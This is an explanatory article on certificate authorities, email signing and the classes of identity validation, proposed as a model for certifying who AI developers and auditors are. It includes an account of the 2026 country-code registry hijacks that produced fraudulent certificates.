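# Certificate authorities as a model for certifying who AI developers and auditors are

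## What a certificate proves and why AI raises the question of identity

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks applicants and signs certificates. A certificate is a short electronic document that ties a cryptographic key to a name or an address. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's site from a copy of it, and email programs use them to check who signed a message. The usual certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, the security specialist Zeltser (2026) traces the practice of building a list of trusted CAs into software to the early X.509 work and to the encryption that Netscape shipped with its browser in 1995.

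People who work with AI models can run into the problem that CAs exist to solve. Suppose an engineer at a hospital receives an email with a file of model weights attached (the numbers that make up a trained model). The sender's name is given as "Calder Ridge AI", an invented lab whose models the hospital already uses. A week later she receives a second email under the name "Penhallow Assurance", another invented firm. The writer introduces Penhallow as Calder Ridge's auditor and attaches a report that the new model passed its safety tests. The engineer has to decide whether to load the weights and whether to believe the report. Real weights often run to many gigabytes and are downloaded instead of emailed, but a signature on a downloaded file works in much the same way.

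### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, Calder Ridge's software reduces it to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the message, and nobody can feasibly make a signature that fits without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this message and that nobody has changed it since.

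It leaves open whose key that is. An impostor can generate a key pair in a second, sign a doctored file and enclose the public key under the name "Calder Ridge AI", and the signature will still verify. Certificates fill this gap. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the base standard for certificates on the internet, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, with a CA's signature to assert the binding. The certificate contains the subject's name, the public key, the name of the CA, a serial number and the dates between which it is valid. Extensions can add details such as the purposes for which the holder may use the key. The CA's signature covers all of this, so any tampering can be detected even if the certificate is sent over hostile networks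 or stored on untrusted servers.

Cooper and colleagues allow a CA to base its belief in the binding on a technical test that only the holder of the private key can pass, on being shown the private key, or simply on the applicant's word. The CA's signature is equally valid in every case, so a certificate's worth depends on the checks behind it. This is why CAs have long sold email certificates in graded classes.

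### One signed email, from sender to recipient

Most email programs that can handle certificates use S/MIME, a standard for signing and encrypting mail. When Calder Ridge sends the weights, its program should sign the message as a whole. *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security* (Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen, 2025) requires every attachment to be inside the protected part of the message. Some programs have instead protected each attachment separately, which lets an attacker remove, replace or reorder the attachments, including the weights, without breaking any signature.

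The program also encloses Calder Ridge's certificate and those of the CAs above it. *Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (S/MIME) Version 4.0 Certificate Handling* (Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, 2019) advises senders to supply this chain up to, but not including, the root, which is a CA that the recipient probably trusts already. A root certificate that came with the message would prove little, since anybody can make one.

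The relying party is the person or program that acts on a certificate, in this case the engineer and her email program. The program recomputes the fingerprint of the message and tests the signature with the public key in Calder Ridge's certificate. It also compares the sender's address, releases@calderridge.example, with the address in the certificate. The certificate names an intermediate CA as its issuer, so the program tests the signature on Calder Ridge's certificate with the intermediate CA's public key, and the signature on the intermediate CA's certificate with the root's. This series of linked certificates is called the chain of trust. The intermediate CA's certificate must also carry a mark that its holder may issue certificates. Without that rule, anyone with an ordinary certificate, including Calder Ridge, could act as a CA and sign certificates for others.

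The program must still check that the certificate has not expired or been revoked. To check expiry, it reads the dates. Revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires, takes more work to check. A CA should revoke a certificate when the holder changes its name, when an employee leaves the organisation that the certificate ties them to, or when someone may have stolen the private key. In the classic method, the CA issues a signed list of revoked serial numbers every hour, day or week, and the program looks for Calder Ridge's number on it. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a revocation may not reach relying parties until the next list comes out, so a thief can use a stolen key for up to a week after the owner reports it. An online query can shorten the delay, but the relying party must then trust the service that answers.

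Schaad and colleagues warn that someone who steals a key can also backdate a signature to before the revocation, or enclose an old revocation list that does not yet include the certificate. They therefore want programs to check the certificate against the current time in most cases and to consult the CA's most recent list.

Gillmor and colleagues list nine ways a signature can fail, and a valid one has to avoid them all. There is less agreement about what a program should do when a signature fails. Schaad and colleagues wanted immediate and noticeable steps to inform the user. Six years later Gillmor and colleagues told programs to treat the message as though it had no signature, and forbade them to present it as more suspicious than ordinary unsigned mail. The later rule fits how forgers behave, since a forger who cannot produce a good signature will usually leave it off. But the checks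 then protect the engineer only if she expects Calder Ridge to sign its mail and notices when a message comes without a signature. Email programs still have no widely shared way of forming that expectation for her.

### Why the recipient trusts the root

The chain ends at a certificate that the root CA signed with its own key, so the signature is not evidence of who the CA is. The engineer's program accepts the certificate because it is already in the root store, the list of CAs that a browser, operating system or email program trusts by default. The software maker chose that list, and the engineer has very likely never seen it.

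Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in an early version of its policy that it would decide which CAs to include in its list by weighing the benefits and risks to typical users, and that its software could then verify certificates without asking those users for permission. Other companies build Mozilla's list into their own products, so one small team's decisions affect people who have never installed Firefox. Other software makers keep their own lists, so the same signed email can pass in one program and fail in another.

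Software makers set conditions for a place in the store. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* announced that each new root would have to serve either websites or email, since the two have different security needs. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* describes a policy, in force since July 2026, that requires a CA to document its practices in enough detail for a competent reviewer to tell what it has committed to. Software makers can also withdraw a root's place, as Google and Mozilla did in October 2026 with a root of the Indian CA eMudhra, after a researcher found that anyone could recover the private keys of eight of its intermediate certificates.

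So the engineer trusts a software maker, which trusts the CA that checked Calder Ridge. Zeltser lists the assumptions behind the original design: CAs would not issue certificates fraudulently, relying parties would honour revocations, and the list of roots would stay stable.

Privacy Enhanced Mail, a 1993 scheme for secure email, used an earlier and different hierarchy. It had a single root at the top, under the auspices of the Internet Society. Below the root were policy authorities, each of which had to publish its policy for certifying users, so that one could serve everyday business mail and another could require checks strict enough for legally binding signatures. Below those were the CAs for particular organisations or regions. A CA could certify only names that fell under its own, so a company's CA could vouch only for the company's staff. The later version of X.509 made this rigid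 structure unnecessary, and Cooper and colleagues leave limits on names optional. A CA without such limits can certify a name anywhere in the world. Anyone designing a hierarchy for AI organisations would have to decide how narrow each issuer's authority should be.

### Address, legal entity and role

Even if every check on the first email succeeds, what the engineer has learned depends on which of three claims the CA tested. People tend to confuse these claims.

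The most modest claim a certificate can support is that the holder of a key controls a particular address. The primary goal of the CA/Browser Forum's *S/MIME Baseline Requirements* (2026), the minimum rules that CAs and software makers have agreed for email certificates, is "reasonable assurance" that the subject controls the domain or mailbox. A "mailbox-validated" certificate establishes only this control. An impostor who registers calderridge-models.example can get a genuine certificate for an address there, and the engineer's program will find that the addresses match. The name "Calder Ridge AI" beside the address does not confirm who the sender is, because the sender can type any name in that field and, as Gillmor and colleagues acknowledge, the tests for a valid signature do not cover it.

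A stronger claim is that the key belongs to a particular legal entity. The CA/Browser Forum defines an "organisation-validated" certificate, which contains the details of a legal entity, and a "sponsor-validated" certificate, which adds a named person associated with one. If the certificate names Calder Ridge AI Ltd, and the CA checked the company's identity properly, the engineer knows which company signed and whom to complain to, but not what the company does. The Forum's definition of a legal entity covers partnerships, trusts, government bodies and anything else with legal standing, so a firm that has never trained a model can qualify as easily as one that has.

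The claims she cares about most are that Calder Ridge developed this model and that Penhallow is its auditor. These are claims about roles, and the standards have a separate instrument for them, called an attribute certificate. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) compares an ordinary certificate to a passport and an attribute certificate to an entry visa. The passport lasts for years and identifies the holder. The visa usually comes from a different authority, expires sooner, and is easier to get once the applicant can show a passport. An attribute certificate contains no public key. It lists attributes such as a role or a security clearance, and it can identify the holder's ordinary certificate by issuer and serial number.

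Farrell and colleagues give two reasons for keeping roles out of the identity certificate. Roles often change on a different schedule from names and keys, so a certificate that combines them goes out of date sooner. Also, the CA that checked the name is usually not the authority on the role and would have to get that information from whoever is. They also want software to distinguish between identical titles from different sources, so that one company's "Administrators group" is not mistaken for another's. "Approved auditor" is similarly ambiguous unless one knows who gave the approval. Attribute certificates are a precedent more in design than in practice, however, since Farrell and colleagues describe their use on the internet as quite limited in 2010.

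| Claim | First email | Second email | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The signer controls Calder Ridge's address | The signer controls Penhallow's address | A CA, by testing the address |
| Legal entity | The key belongs to Calder Ridge AI Ltd | The key belongs to Penhallow Assurance LLP | A CA, with the help of company registers |
| Role | Calder Ridge developed this model | Penhallow audits Calder Ridge | For the model, whoever has evidence of its training; for the audit, Calder Ridge or a body that approves auditors |

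Of the two role claims, Penhallow's concerns an appointment, which somebody made and can end, while Calder Ridge's concerns a fact about the past. A signature on the weights does little to establish that fact, because anyone who has downloaded the file can sign it under their own valid certificate.

The CA hierarchy already certifies one role, that of being a CA. The mark in an intermediate CA's certificate is a role claim, and it works because the body that signs the certificate also grants the power to act as a CA. Certifying other roles may require the same condition. For AI developers and auditors, the question is which of three claims such a hierarchy can support, namely control of an address, legal identity, or role.

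### Who needs the answer

Nobody can vet a downloaded model by reading the file, because tampered and genuine weights are both long runs of numbers. A user who already knows Calder Ridge's real address may need only the first claim and assurance that the file did not change in transit, but a newcomer who found the model through a search needs to know who made it.

Regulators who receive safety reports, by contrast, most need the second claim, because a legal duty to report falls on a legal entity. The claim must be strong enough that the company cannot later disown its report and that a prankster or competitor cannot file one in the company's name.

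Now suppose Penhallow's email had gone to Calder Ridge and requested access to an unreleased model. If the lab had hired Penhallow itself, it would already know that Penhallow was the auditor and wouldn't need a certificate to prove it. It would still need proof that the sender was from Penhallow, and an identity certificate could supply most of that. If a regulator had chosen Penhallow, the lab would also need evidence of the appointment.

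The reader of an audit report has the least information to rely on. The hospital engineer did not hire Penhallow and may never have heard of it, and the report may have reached her through several other people. She needs to know that the text is unaltered, which firm signed it, and whether anyone qualified to judge recognizes that firm as an auditor, though none of this would show that the audit was done carefully.

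## What class 1 and class 2 checks involve

In May 1997 the American CA VeriSign published a practice statement, which sets out how a CA checks applicants and what it promises. VeriSign (1997) offered three classes of certificate and let customers choose the one they needed. CAs and their customers still use the names "class 1" and "class 2", but the original checks differed from what people now tend to assume.

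### VeriSign's three classes

VeriSign sold class 1 certificates to individuals only. It checked that the combination of the applicant's name and email address was not already in its records, and it made a limited check of the address. If someone applied by email, VeriSign sent the certificate to the address the application came from. It did not verify the name, which it called "nonverified subscriber information", and it accepted aliases. The process took two hours at most. VeriSign warned customers not to rely on class 1 where they needed proof of identity, but noted that a recipient could use it to tell that a second message came from the same person as the first, even without knowing who that person was.

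Class 2 was also for individuals only. The applicant supplied a name, a postal address and other personal details, and an automated process compared them with consumer databases, such as those of credit bureaus. If the details matched under VeriSign's own criteria, the applicant received a provisional certificate that lasted 21 days. VeriSign then posted a letter with a PIN to the address in the application, and asked the recipient to cancel if an impostor had applied. If nobody cancelled the certificate within the 21 days, it became a normal one, valid for a year.

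The procedure's weakness is that VeriSign took silence as confirmation. Suppose a thief knew enough about a Calder Ridge employee to match her credit file. The letter would go to her home, but if she was travelling or threw it out as junk mail, the thief would get a full class 2 certificate in her name. He could also sign messages with the provisional certificate while the letter was in the post. VeriSign described the assurance as "reasonable, but not foolproof".

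Class 3 was open to individuals and organisations. Individuals had to appear in person, with identity documents, before a notary or a local registration authority (a body that checks applicants on a CA's behalf). For organisations, a personal appearance was optional. A third party compared the organisation's name, address and registration details with business databases and made inquiries at government agencies. It also supplied telephone numbers for a call-back, in which the caller could confirm, for example, that the applicant held the position they claimed. The number had to come from someone other than the applicant, since an impostor would give their own. These checks took one to five business days.

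The common description of class 2 as the level that covers organisations therefore simplifies the history. In 1997 Calder Ridge AI Ltd could not have bought a class 1 or class 2 certificate and would have had to apply for class 3. "Class 2 validation" is now usually used more loosely to mean any check on who the applicant is, including most of what VeriSign did for class 3.

The classes also covered more than identity. A class 1 CA could protect its own signing key with software alone, while class 2 and class 3 CAs needed secure hardware. VeriSign recommended that class 1 customers protect their private keys with encryption software and required customers in the higher classes to do so, but it admitted that CAs could not check whether customers complied. A class number therefore covered some things that VeriSign had tested and others that it had only asked for, and a relying party could not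 tell which were which without reading the practice statement. Designers of tiers for AI organisations could easily make the same mistake, for instance by including a lab's security promises in a tier that people assume is fully checked.

### The four current profiles

Today's rules are in the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly‐Trusted S/MIME Certificates* (2026). The first version took effect in September 2023, 26 years after VeriSign's statement. The Forum revises the rules every few months, and has released two versions since version 1.0.15 came out in July 2026. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SMC018* (2026), adopted in September as version 1.0.16, narrows the purposes for which a CA may issue an email certificate. Version 1.0.17, released on 20 November, changes the records that CAs must keep of their checks. Neither changes how a CA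 checks a mailbox or an organisation.

The Forum divides email certificates into four profiles, according to whom or what the certificate names. Every profile requires proof of control over the mailbox, and three also require identity checks.

| Profile | Control of the mailbox | Identity of the organisation | Identity of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox-validated | Checked | Not checked | Not checked |
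| Organisation-validated | Checked | Checked | Not checked |
| Sponsor-validated | Checked | Checked | Checked, often by the employer |
| Individual-validated | Checked | Not checked | Checked |

These profiles have no overall ranking, because organisation-validated and individual-validated certificates verify different things. The sponsor-validated profile, which names both a person and an organisation, comes closest to a top level, though its check on the person may be its weakest part.

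The current rules are much stricter than VeriSign's about unverified information. A CA may no longer include anything about the holder that it has not verified, so certificates can't carry unchecked names as the old class 1 did. A mailbox-validated certificate has no field for a person's or company's name. The CA must also include a numeric code that lets software identify which of the four profiles the certificate follows. But the rules apply to CAs, not to the makers of email programs, so they do not require a program to show the hospital engineer which profile she is looking at.

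### How a CA tests control of a mailbox

Suppose Calder Ridge wants a certificate for releases@calderridge.example. An employee's program generates a key pair and sends the CA a request with the public key and the address. The CA generates a random value with at least 112 bits of randomness, which makes it infeasible to guess. It emails the value to that address and shares it in no other way. The employee must send back a response that uses the value, and the CA may accept that response only within 24 hours of creating the value. Each new email from the CA must contain a new value. An automated version of this exchange has the same time limit.

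A correct response shows only that someone who could read the mailbox that day wanted the certificate. An intruder with access to the mailbox would pass as easily as the employee.

Alternatively, Calder Ridge can prove that it controls the whole domain, calderridge.example. The CA must check this using a method that the Forum approves for website certificates, such as asking the applicant to publish a particular value in the domain's public records. The Forum treats whoever controls the domain as authorised to act for its account holders, so Calder Ridge's IT department can obtain certificates for every member of staff without any of them answering an email. A domain that belongs to a parent company or subsidiary also counts. The remaining option is to prove control of the mail server that receives the domain's messages, which would suit a company that runs email for others.

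Since March 2025, CAs using any method have had to check whether the domain's owner has published a list of the CAs that may issue certificates for its addresses. Since May 2025, they have also had to repeat domain checks from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who can deceive one part of the network does not automatically deceive the CA.

A CA may delegate its other identity checks to outside firms, but the CA/Browser Forum forbids it to delegate the check that an applicant controls an email address. The result of this check also expires soonest. A CA can rely on an answered email for 30 days, and on proof of control over a domain or mail server for 398 days. After that, it must repeat the check before issuing another certificate.

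### How a CA checks an organisation

For an organisation-validated certificate the CA has to establish that the company exists, and then that the applicant speaks for it.

The CA first collects the company's formal name, the jurisdiction where it is registered and an identifying number. It can confirm the name in any of four ways. The most direct is to check with a government agency in the place where the company was formed, which for Calder Ridge would be the British company register. The CA can also visit the company's premises, send an agent, or accept an attestation, which the CA/Browser Forum defines as a letter from an accountant, lawyer, government official or other reliable third party. The letter must come with a copy of the supporting documents, such as articles of incorporation, and the CA must contact the writer to confirm that it is authentic.

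The fourth kind of evidence is a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a unique code for a registered organisation that anyone can look up in a global public database. The CA must check the record with the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation and confirm that the registration is in order, the entity is active, and the record's status is "fully corroborated". It must reject an LEI if the record is only partly corroborated, if corroboration is pending, or if the data came from the company alone. Otherwise, a company could enter its own claims in the database and then present the entry to a CA as independent evidence.

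An LEI saves work because somebody has already compared the company's details with an outside source, but the CA is then relying on a check it did not make. A scheme for AI developers that accepted an existing certificate as proof of identity would also rely on someone else's check, and its designers would need a similar rule about which kinds of earlier check are good enough.

Since September 2024, a CA that relies on a government record or an attestation has also had to confirm that the company's status is not "ceased", "inactive" or equivalent. The Forum sets no such test for a site visit, but a visit alone is never sufficient, because the CA must still take the company's registration number from a register that a government maintains or authorises.

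That number goes into the certificate. For Calder Ridge it might read NTRGB-12345678, where "NTR" stands for a national trade register, "GB" for Great Britain, and the digits are the company's number there. An LEI can take its place, and government bodies that have no number receive a code such as GOVUS. The number is useful because the Forum does not require names to be unique. The engineer can use it to find the exact company in the register and see its directors and history.

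AI companies are often better known by a product or brand than by their legal name. A CA may include a trading name if the company has registered it with the appropriate government agency and the registration is still valid. If both names appear, the trading name comes first, followed by the legal name in brackets. Calder Ridge could not have the name of its most popular model added just because customers recognise it.

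None of this shows that the applicant represents the company. Company registers are public, and an impostor can easily copy Calder Ridge's name and number from one. The CA must therefore contact the company, using a postal address, telephone number or email address that it verified from a source other than the applicant, and confirm that the applicant has authority to request certificates. This is the modern version of VeriSign's call-back, and much of the value of an organisation-validated certificate depends on it.

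A CA can reuse its check of an organisation for new certificates for 825 days, or about two years and three months, before it must repeat the check. The confirmation of the applicant's authority lasts equally long, unless a contract between the CA and the company sets another term, which can be indefinite. So a certificate issued today may depend on a telephone call from the summer of 2024. Within two years, an AI start-up may merge with another company and change its name. A CA must revoke a certificate within five days if the information in it has changed materially, but the five days start only when the CA learns of the change.

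### When an organisation vouches for its own staff

To certify a named person, a CA usually examines a passport, identity card or driving licence. The applicant can show the original in person or over live video, and an agent of the CA compares the photograph with the applicant's face. CAs may also accept passports with a chip, some European electronic identity schemes, a statement from a notary and, since March 2026, driving licences stored on a phone.

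That would be slow for a company with a thousand employees, so the Forum allows a shortcut. The CA can appoint the company as an "enterprise registration authority", which approves certificates for its own people. The CA first checks the company's identity and its control of the email domain. The company can then request sponsor-validated certificates for its staff, and its own records are sufficient evidence of who each person is, so the CA doesn't need to see their passports.

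VeriSign had a similar arrangement in 1997. Outside organisations could act as local registration authorities, and VeriSign did not send its confirmation letter for class 2 certificates these organisations approved.

The Forum limits whose certificates a company can approve. In its example, "ABC Co." cannot approve a certificate in the name of "XYZ Co." unless the two are affiliated or ABC is XYZ's agent. The CA must write this limit into its contract with the company and monitor compliance. Penhallow could therefore vouch for its own auditors, but it could not approve a certificate in Calder Ridge's name merely because it had audited the lab.

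The exception for affiliates may cover minority investors. The CA/Browser Forum counts two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or a third controls both, and a company can control another with as little as 10% of the votes if local law treats that share as control. Some AI developers have large corporate investors. If the law where Calder Ridge is registered treated a 15% voting stake as control, a corporate investor with that stake could approve certificates in Calder Ridge's name.

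An employer usually knows who works for it better than a CA does. The arrangement fails when the relying party doubts the employer itself. A sham audit firm that is a properly registered company can issue certificates to as many "staff" as it likes, under names from its own files. A company that doesn't act as its own registration authority can still confirm in writing that someone works for it, but the CA must then check the person's identity separately. The code in the certificate is the same in both cases, so the reader of an audit report cannot tell from it whether anyone outside Penhallow looked at the auditor's passport.

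Sponsor-validated certificates may also contain a pseudonym instead of a name, if someone has verified the person behind it. The Forum gives the example of officials whose decisions must be traceable to individuals, although their role matters more than their names. An audit firm could do the same for staff who worry about harassment.

### Website certificates and the old classes

Website certificates have their own grades. Domain validation (DV) shows that the applicant controls a domain. Organisation validation (OV) also checks the legal entity behind the site, and extended validation (EV) checks that entity more strictly. The three systems match only roughly.

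| VeriSign class in 1997 | What VeriSign checked | Nearest email profile today | Nearest website grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | An individual's email address, to a limited extent | Mailbox-validated | DV |
| Class 2 | An individual's details against databases, then a postal address | Individual-validated, with stronger evidence | None |
| Class 3, for individuals | Identity documents, in person | Individual-validated | None |
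| Class 3, for organisations | Business records, with call-backs | Organisation-validated | OV |
| No separate class | | Sponsor-validated | None |
| No separate class | | None | EV |

Even the closest matches are imperfect. DV requires control of a domain, while anyone with a free webmail account can pass the check for a mailbox-validated certificate. VeriSign's class 2 has no real successor, because a match with a credit file is no longer enough to put a person's name in an email certificate. EV has no counterpart in email. It involves more work than OV, but the extra work still goes into establishing who the company is.

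The old names are also disappearing from the market. DigiCert, a large CA, retired its "Class 1" email product in July 2025. That same month, the Forum stopped CAs from using the "legacy" versions of the four profiles, which had allowed some of the CAs' older practices. Mailbox validation continues under the two remaining versions, "multipurpose" and "strict", so customers can still buy what people usually mean by class 1 under another name.

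### What Calder Ridge's certificate would contain

Suppose Calder Ridge applies for a certificate under each profile, and Ruth Pellow, an invented employee, is in charge of releasing its models. The hospital engineer could open each certificate and find the following.

| Profile | Main contents | What the engineer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox-validated | releases@calderridge.example | The signer controlled this mailbox or was authorised to act for its holder |
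| Organisation-validated | The same address; Calder Ridge AI Ltd; NTRGB-12345678 | The registered company with this number approved the certificate |
| Sponsor-validated | ruth.pellow@calderridge.example; Ruth Pellow; Head of Model Releases; Calder Ridge AI Ltd; NTRGB-12345678 | The company, and possibly only the company, confirmed that Pellow works there |
| Individual-validated | ruth.pellow@calderridge.example; Ruth Pellow | A person of this name proved her identity, and the CA did not check her employer |

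The organisation-validated certificate is probably the best choice for model releases, because it names the legally responsible body and doesn't have to change when Pellow leaves. A signature under the individual-validated certificate would be hard to interpret, because the company's name would appear only in the email address.

The only field that resembles a role claim is Pellow's job title. A title must be either a position in an organisation or the designation of a regulated profession, and someone must verify it against documents, a reliable source of data or an attestation. If the company acts as its own registration authority, its staff records are enough. Penhallow could therefore have "Lead AI Auditor" added after the name of anyone it had given that title, and the claim would be true, but only as a description of how Penhallow arranges its staff.

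There is no such field for the organisation itself. CAs once used the "organisational unit" field more freely, but the Forum now restricts it to the legal name of an affiliate, so it can't hold a phrase like "frontier model developer". Both remaining versions of the profile also forbid any further fields in the part of the certificate that describes the holder.

A CA could still put a role claim in an extension. The CA/Browser Forum permits extensions that an open standard defines for use by other organisations, as long as the CA has validated the contents under its published practices. One existing extension contains an LEI linked to a person's role in an organisation, and the CA must verify that the LEI belongs to both the person and the organisation in the certificate. A similar extension for model developers would need a standard that defines "developer" and a way for a CA to check the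 claim.

The changes the Forum adopted in September could affect audit firms in particular. The "multipurpose" version of each profile was meant to let one certificate serve for both email and signed documents. From July 2027, according to the CA/Browser Forum, email certificates may be marked only for protecting email and, optionally, for logging in to services. Penhallow may then need a second certificate, issued under different rules, if it wants to sign the audit report itself so that the signature stays with the file when a reader passes it on without the original email.

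## How proof of address control fails

A CA can follow the rules for a class 1 check exactly, and the recipient can still be deceived. The recipient may think the certificate proves more than it does, or someone other than the expected sender may control the address.

### Readers mistake a valid signature for a verified person

In 2001, class 1 certificates could still contain an unchecked name. An impostor could open a webmail account, apply to a CA as "Ruth Pellow" and get a certificate by answering the CA's email. When he sent a signed message, the recipient's program would find that the name on it matched the name in his certificate and report a valid signature, although the CA had checked only that he controlled the address. Levi and Koç (2001) called this "garbage-in, gospel-out" in *Risks in Email Security*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, and stressed that it was not a bug,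 since the system was working as designed.

Levi and Koç thought that a class 1 signature could be worse than none, because people might be wary of an unsigned message but were likely to trust a signed one. CAs published disclaimers in their practice statements and in the certificates, but few recipients would look for them once the email program had reported a good signature.

Some CAs, including GlobalSign, left the holder's name out of class 1 certificates. Levi and Koç approved but doubted that this would be enough, because people who ignore disclaimers will also overlook a missing name. Omitting the name also created a new problem, because the holder could use one certificate to pose as several people. Levi and Koç wanted email programs to display a box warning that nobody had validated the sender's identity.

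The column presents an argument but no user tests, so it doesn't show how many people make this mistake. Its reasoning still applies because the CA/Browser Forum has since made GlobalSign's practice compulsory. An impostor with a mailbox-validated certificate could sign one message as Ruth Pellow and another as Calder Ridge's finance director, and both signatures would verify. Email programs could use the profile code in the certificate to trigger the warning that Levi and Koç wanted, but the warning is still optional.

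Levi and Koç expected class 1 certificates to disappear gradually as people came to understand their limits. They also observed that CAs would lose too many customers by refusing to sell them, and this observation has held up better than the forecast. Mailbox validation is still used, though the name "class 1" has fallen out of use. Domain validation, the equivalent for websites, arrived in 2002, the year after their column, and became very successful. It requires no paperwork, software can complete it in under a minute, and browsers display the certificate the same way as one issued after stricter checks. *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of one large CA that had handled requests for more than 400 million domains in 90 days.

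### Lookalike addresses

A recipient who understands all this can still be fooled by an address that resembles the right one, such as releases@calderridge-models.example. The impostor who registered that domain does control the address, so he passes the CA's check. The CA has no reason to check whether the address belongs to the lab the hospital engineer has in mind, and no list to check it against. As far as the CA knows, the domain could belong to a reseller, a subsidiary or a fan.

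Criminals already use such names to pose as AI companies. CircleID's *From Hitting Connect to Getting Fake AI Ads* describes a phishing campaign that impersonated major AI brands, and gives evidence that 44 of the domains involved were registered with malicious intent.

Most defences for address checks protect a domain from people who do not control it, so they do not stop an impostor who uses his own domain. A CA that repeats the check from several places on the internet will get the same correct answer each time. A domain owner can publish a list of permitted CAs, called a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, but here the impostor writes this record himself. He can also switch on DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects a domain's records from tampering. According to the IETF's *CAA Security Tag* (2025), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, even a check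 with full cryptographic protection implies nothing about the holder's identity beyond the domain name.

Calder Ridge could also search the public Certificate Transparency logs, where CAs record website certificates, for new names that resemble its own. This would help a little, but an impostor who only sends email doesn't need a website certificate and may never appear in the logs. The engineer's best protection is to already know the right address from a contract or earlier dealings with the lab.

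### The registry hijacks of September 2026

Knowing the right address does not help if someone else has taken it over. The Domain Name System (DNS), which directs internet traffic for each domain to the right machines, is a hierarchy. Each country-code ending, such as .gh for Ghana, has a registry whose records direct queries about each domain to its owner's servers. A CA checking who controls google.com.gh therefore depends on the .gh registry.

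In September 2026, attackers compromised the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that the attackers altered authoritative DNS records, which the rest of the internet accepts as definitive, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations' domains.

A CA can check that an applicant controls a domain by asking them to add a particular value to its DNS records. An attacker who has taken over those records can also add the value, and the CA will then issue a genuine certificate to the wrong person. Arntz (2026) points out in *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services* that the attackers did not break any encryption or get into Google's systems. To use a certificate, they would also have had to send victims to their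 own server, which control of the DNS records also allows.

The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from the public logs. Its reporter found 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains.

| Registry | First entries in the logs | Google and YouTube certificates | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September, 11:03 to 11:59 | 2 | 26 September |
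| .sl | 25 September, 04:36 to 06:07 | 6 | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 27 September, 03:33 to 04:37 | 4 | 1 October |

All 12 certificates were domain-validated. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates automatically, supplied 11, and another CA, ZeroSSL, supplied one. For each of the seven domains, the attackers obtained a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under the domain. A Let's Encrypt staff member confirmed that the CA had issued, and since revoked, certificates for Google and YouTube names.

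The technology site iTnews found more certificates by comparing the logs with the list of certificates that Google's Chrome browser blocks. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that iTnews identified 32, most of them issued within about 90 minutes of one another in each attack. Cloudflare's CA issued one of them, for a domain linked to another major technology company. Nobody has independently reproduced this count, but it is compatible with the lower one because The Hacker News searched only for a small set of Google and YouTube names. The true total may be higher. Google published no figure, and Arntz quotes its warning that it could not guarantee it had identified every affected domain.

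Google also said that, given the nature of the attacks, it had no reason to believe that the issuing CAs had done anything wrong. Its judgement carries some weight because it was one of the victims and also runs a root programme, which can remove careless CAs from its root store. The CAs had made the right check, but the only source that could have given them correct information gave them false information.

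These were website certificates, but the attackers could probably have obtained email certificates in the same way. Someone who controls a domain's DNS records can redirect its incoming mail, including the random value that a CA sends to an address such as releases@calderridge.example. The alternative, checking control of the whole domain, also relies on DNS.

An attacker can take over a single domain without compromising a registry. Most organisations register their domain through a company called a registrar and manage it through the registrar's web portal. According to *Domijn* (2026), a study of registrars' security, someone logged in to the portal can change which servers answer for the domain and get the codes for moving it to another registrar. A thief with Calder Ridge's portal password could therefore take over both its website and its email. *Domijn* also reports a lack of scientific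 work on how likely such takeovers are, so a CA has little basis for estimating the risk.

### Which defences would have stopped the hijackers

A CA can check a domain from several places. If an attacker diverts the CA's request from Frankfurt to a false server, but its requests from Tokyo and Chicago reach the real one, the answers disagree and the CA refuses the certificate. Cimaszewski and colleagues regard this improvement as only heuristic, meaning that it makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out. The method is useless against a registry takeover, because the registry sends requests from every location to the attacker.

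Replacing older methods would not have helped either. Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods* announces the end of 11 ways of checking control of a website's domain, including those that use post, telephone calls or email. The automated checks that CAs are moving to are harder to trick in ordinary circumstances, but they rely on the DNS, which was returning the attackers' answers in September.

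#### Records that name the permitted CAs

Anyone can request a certificate for any domain, as Ristić (2026) notes in *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, and will receive it if the check succeeds. A basic CAA record restricts only which CAs can issue the certificate. An extended version also names the owner's account at the CA and the permitted method of checking, so a stranger who applies to a permitted CA is still refused. Some CAs already honour the extended version, and from March 2027 all of them must do so for website certificates.

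The September attackers could have deleted or rewritten any such record, because they controlled the place where owners publish it. Renken (2019) had noted this limit seven years earlier in *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking*, a message to a network operators' mailing list. He welcomed the extended version as stronger protection against most attacks "short of a registry or registrar hijack".

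CAA records are more useful once the owner has the domain back. CAs can reuse a proof of control, so an attacker who passed the check during the hijack could get more certificates afterwards. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's advice that owners restore a strict CAA record, which stops attackers from reusing an old proof.

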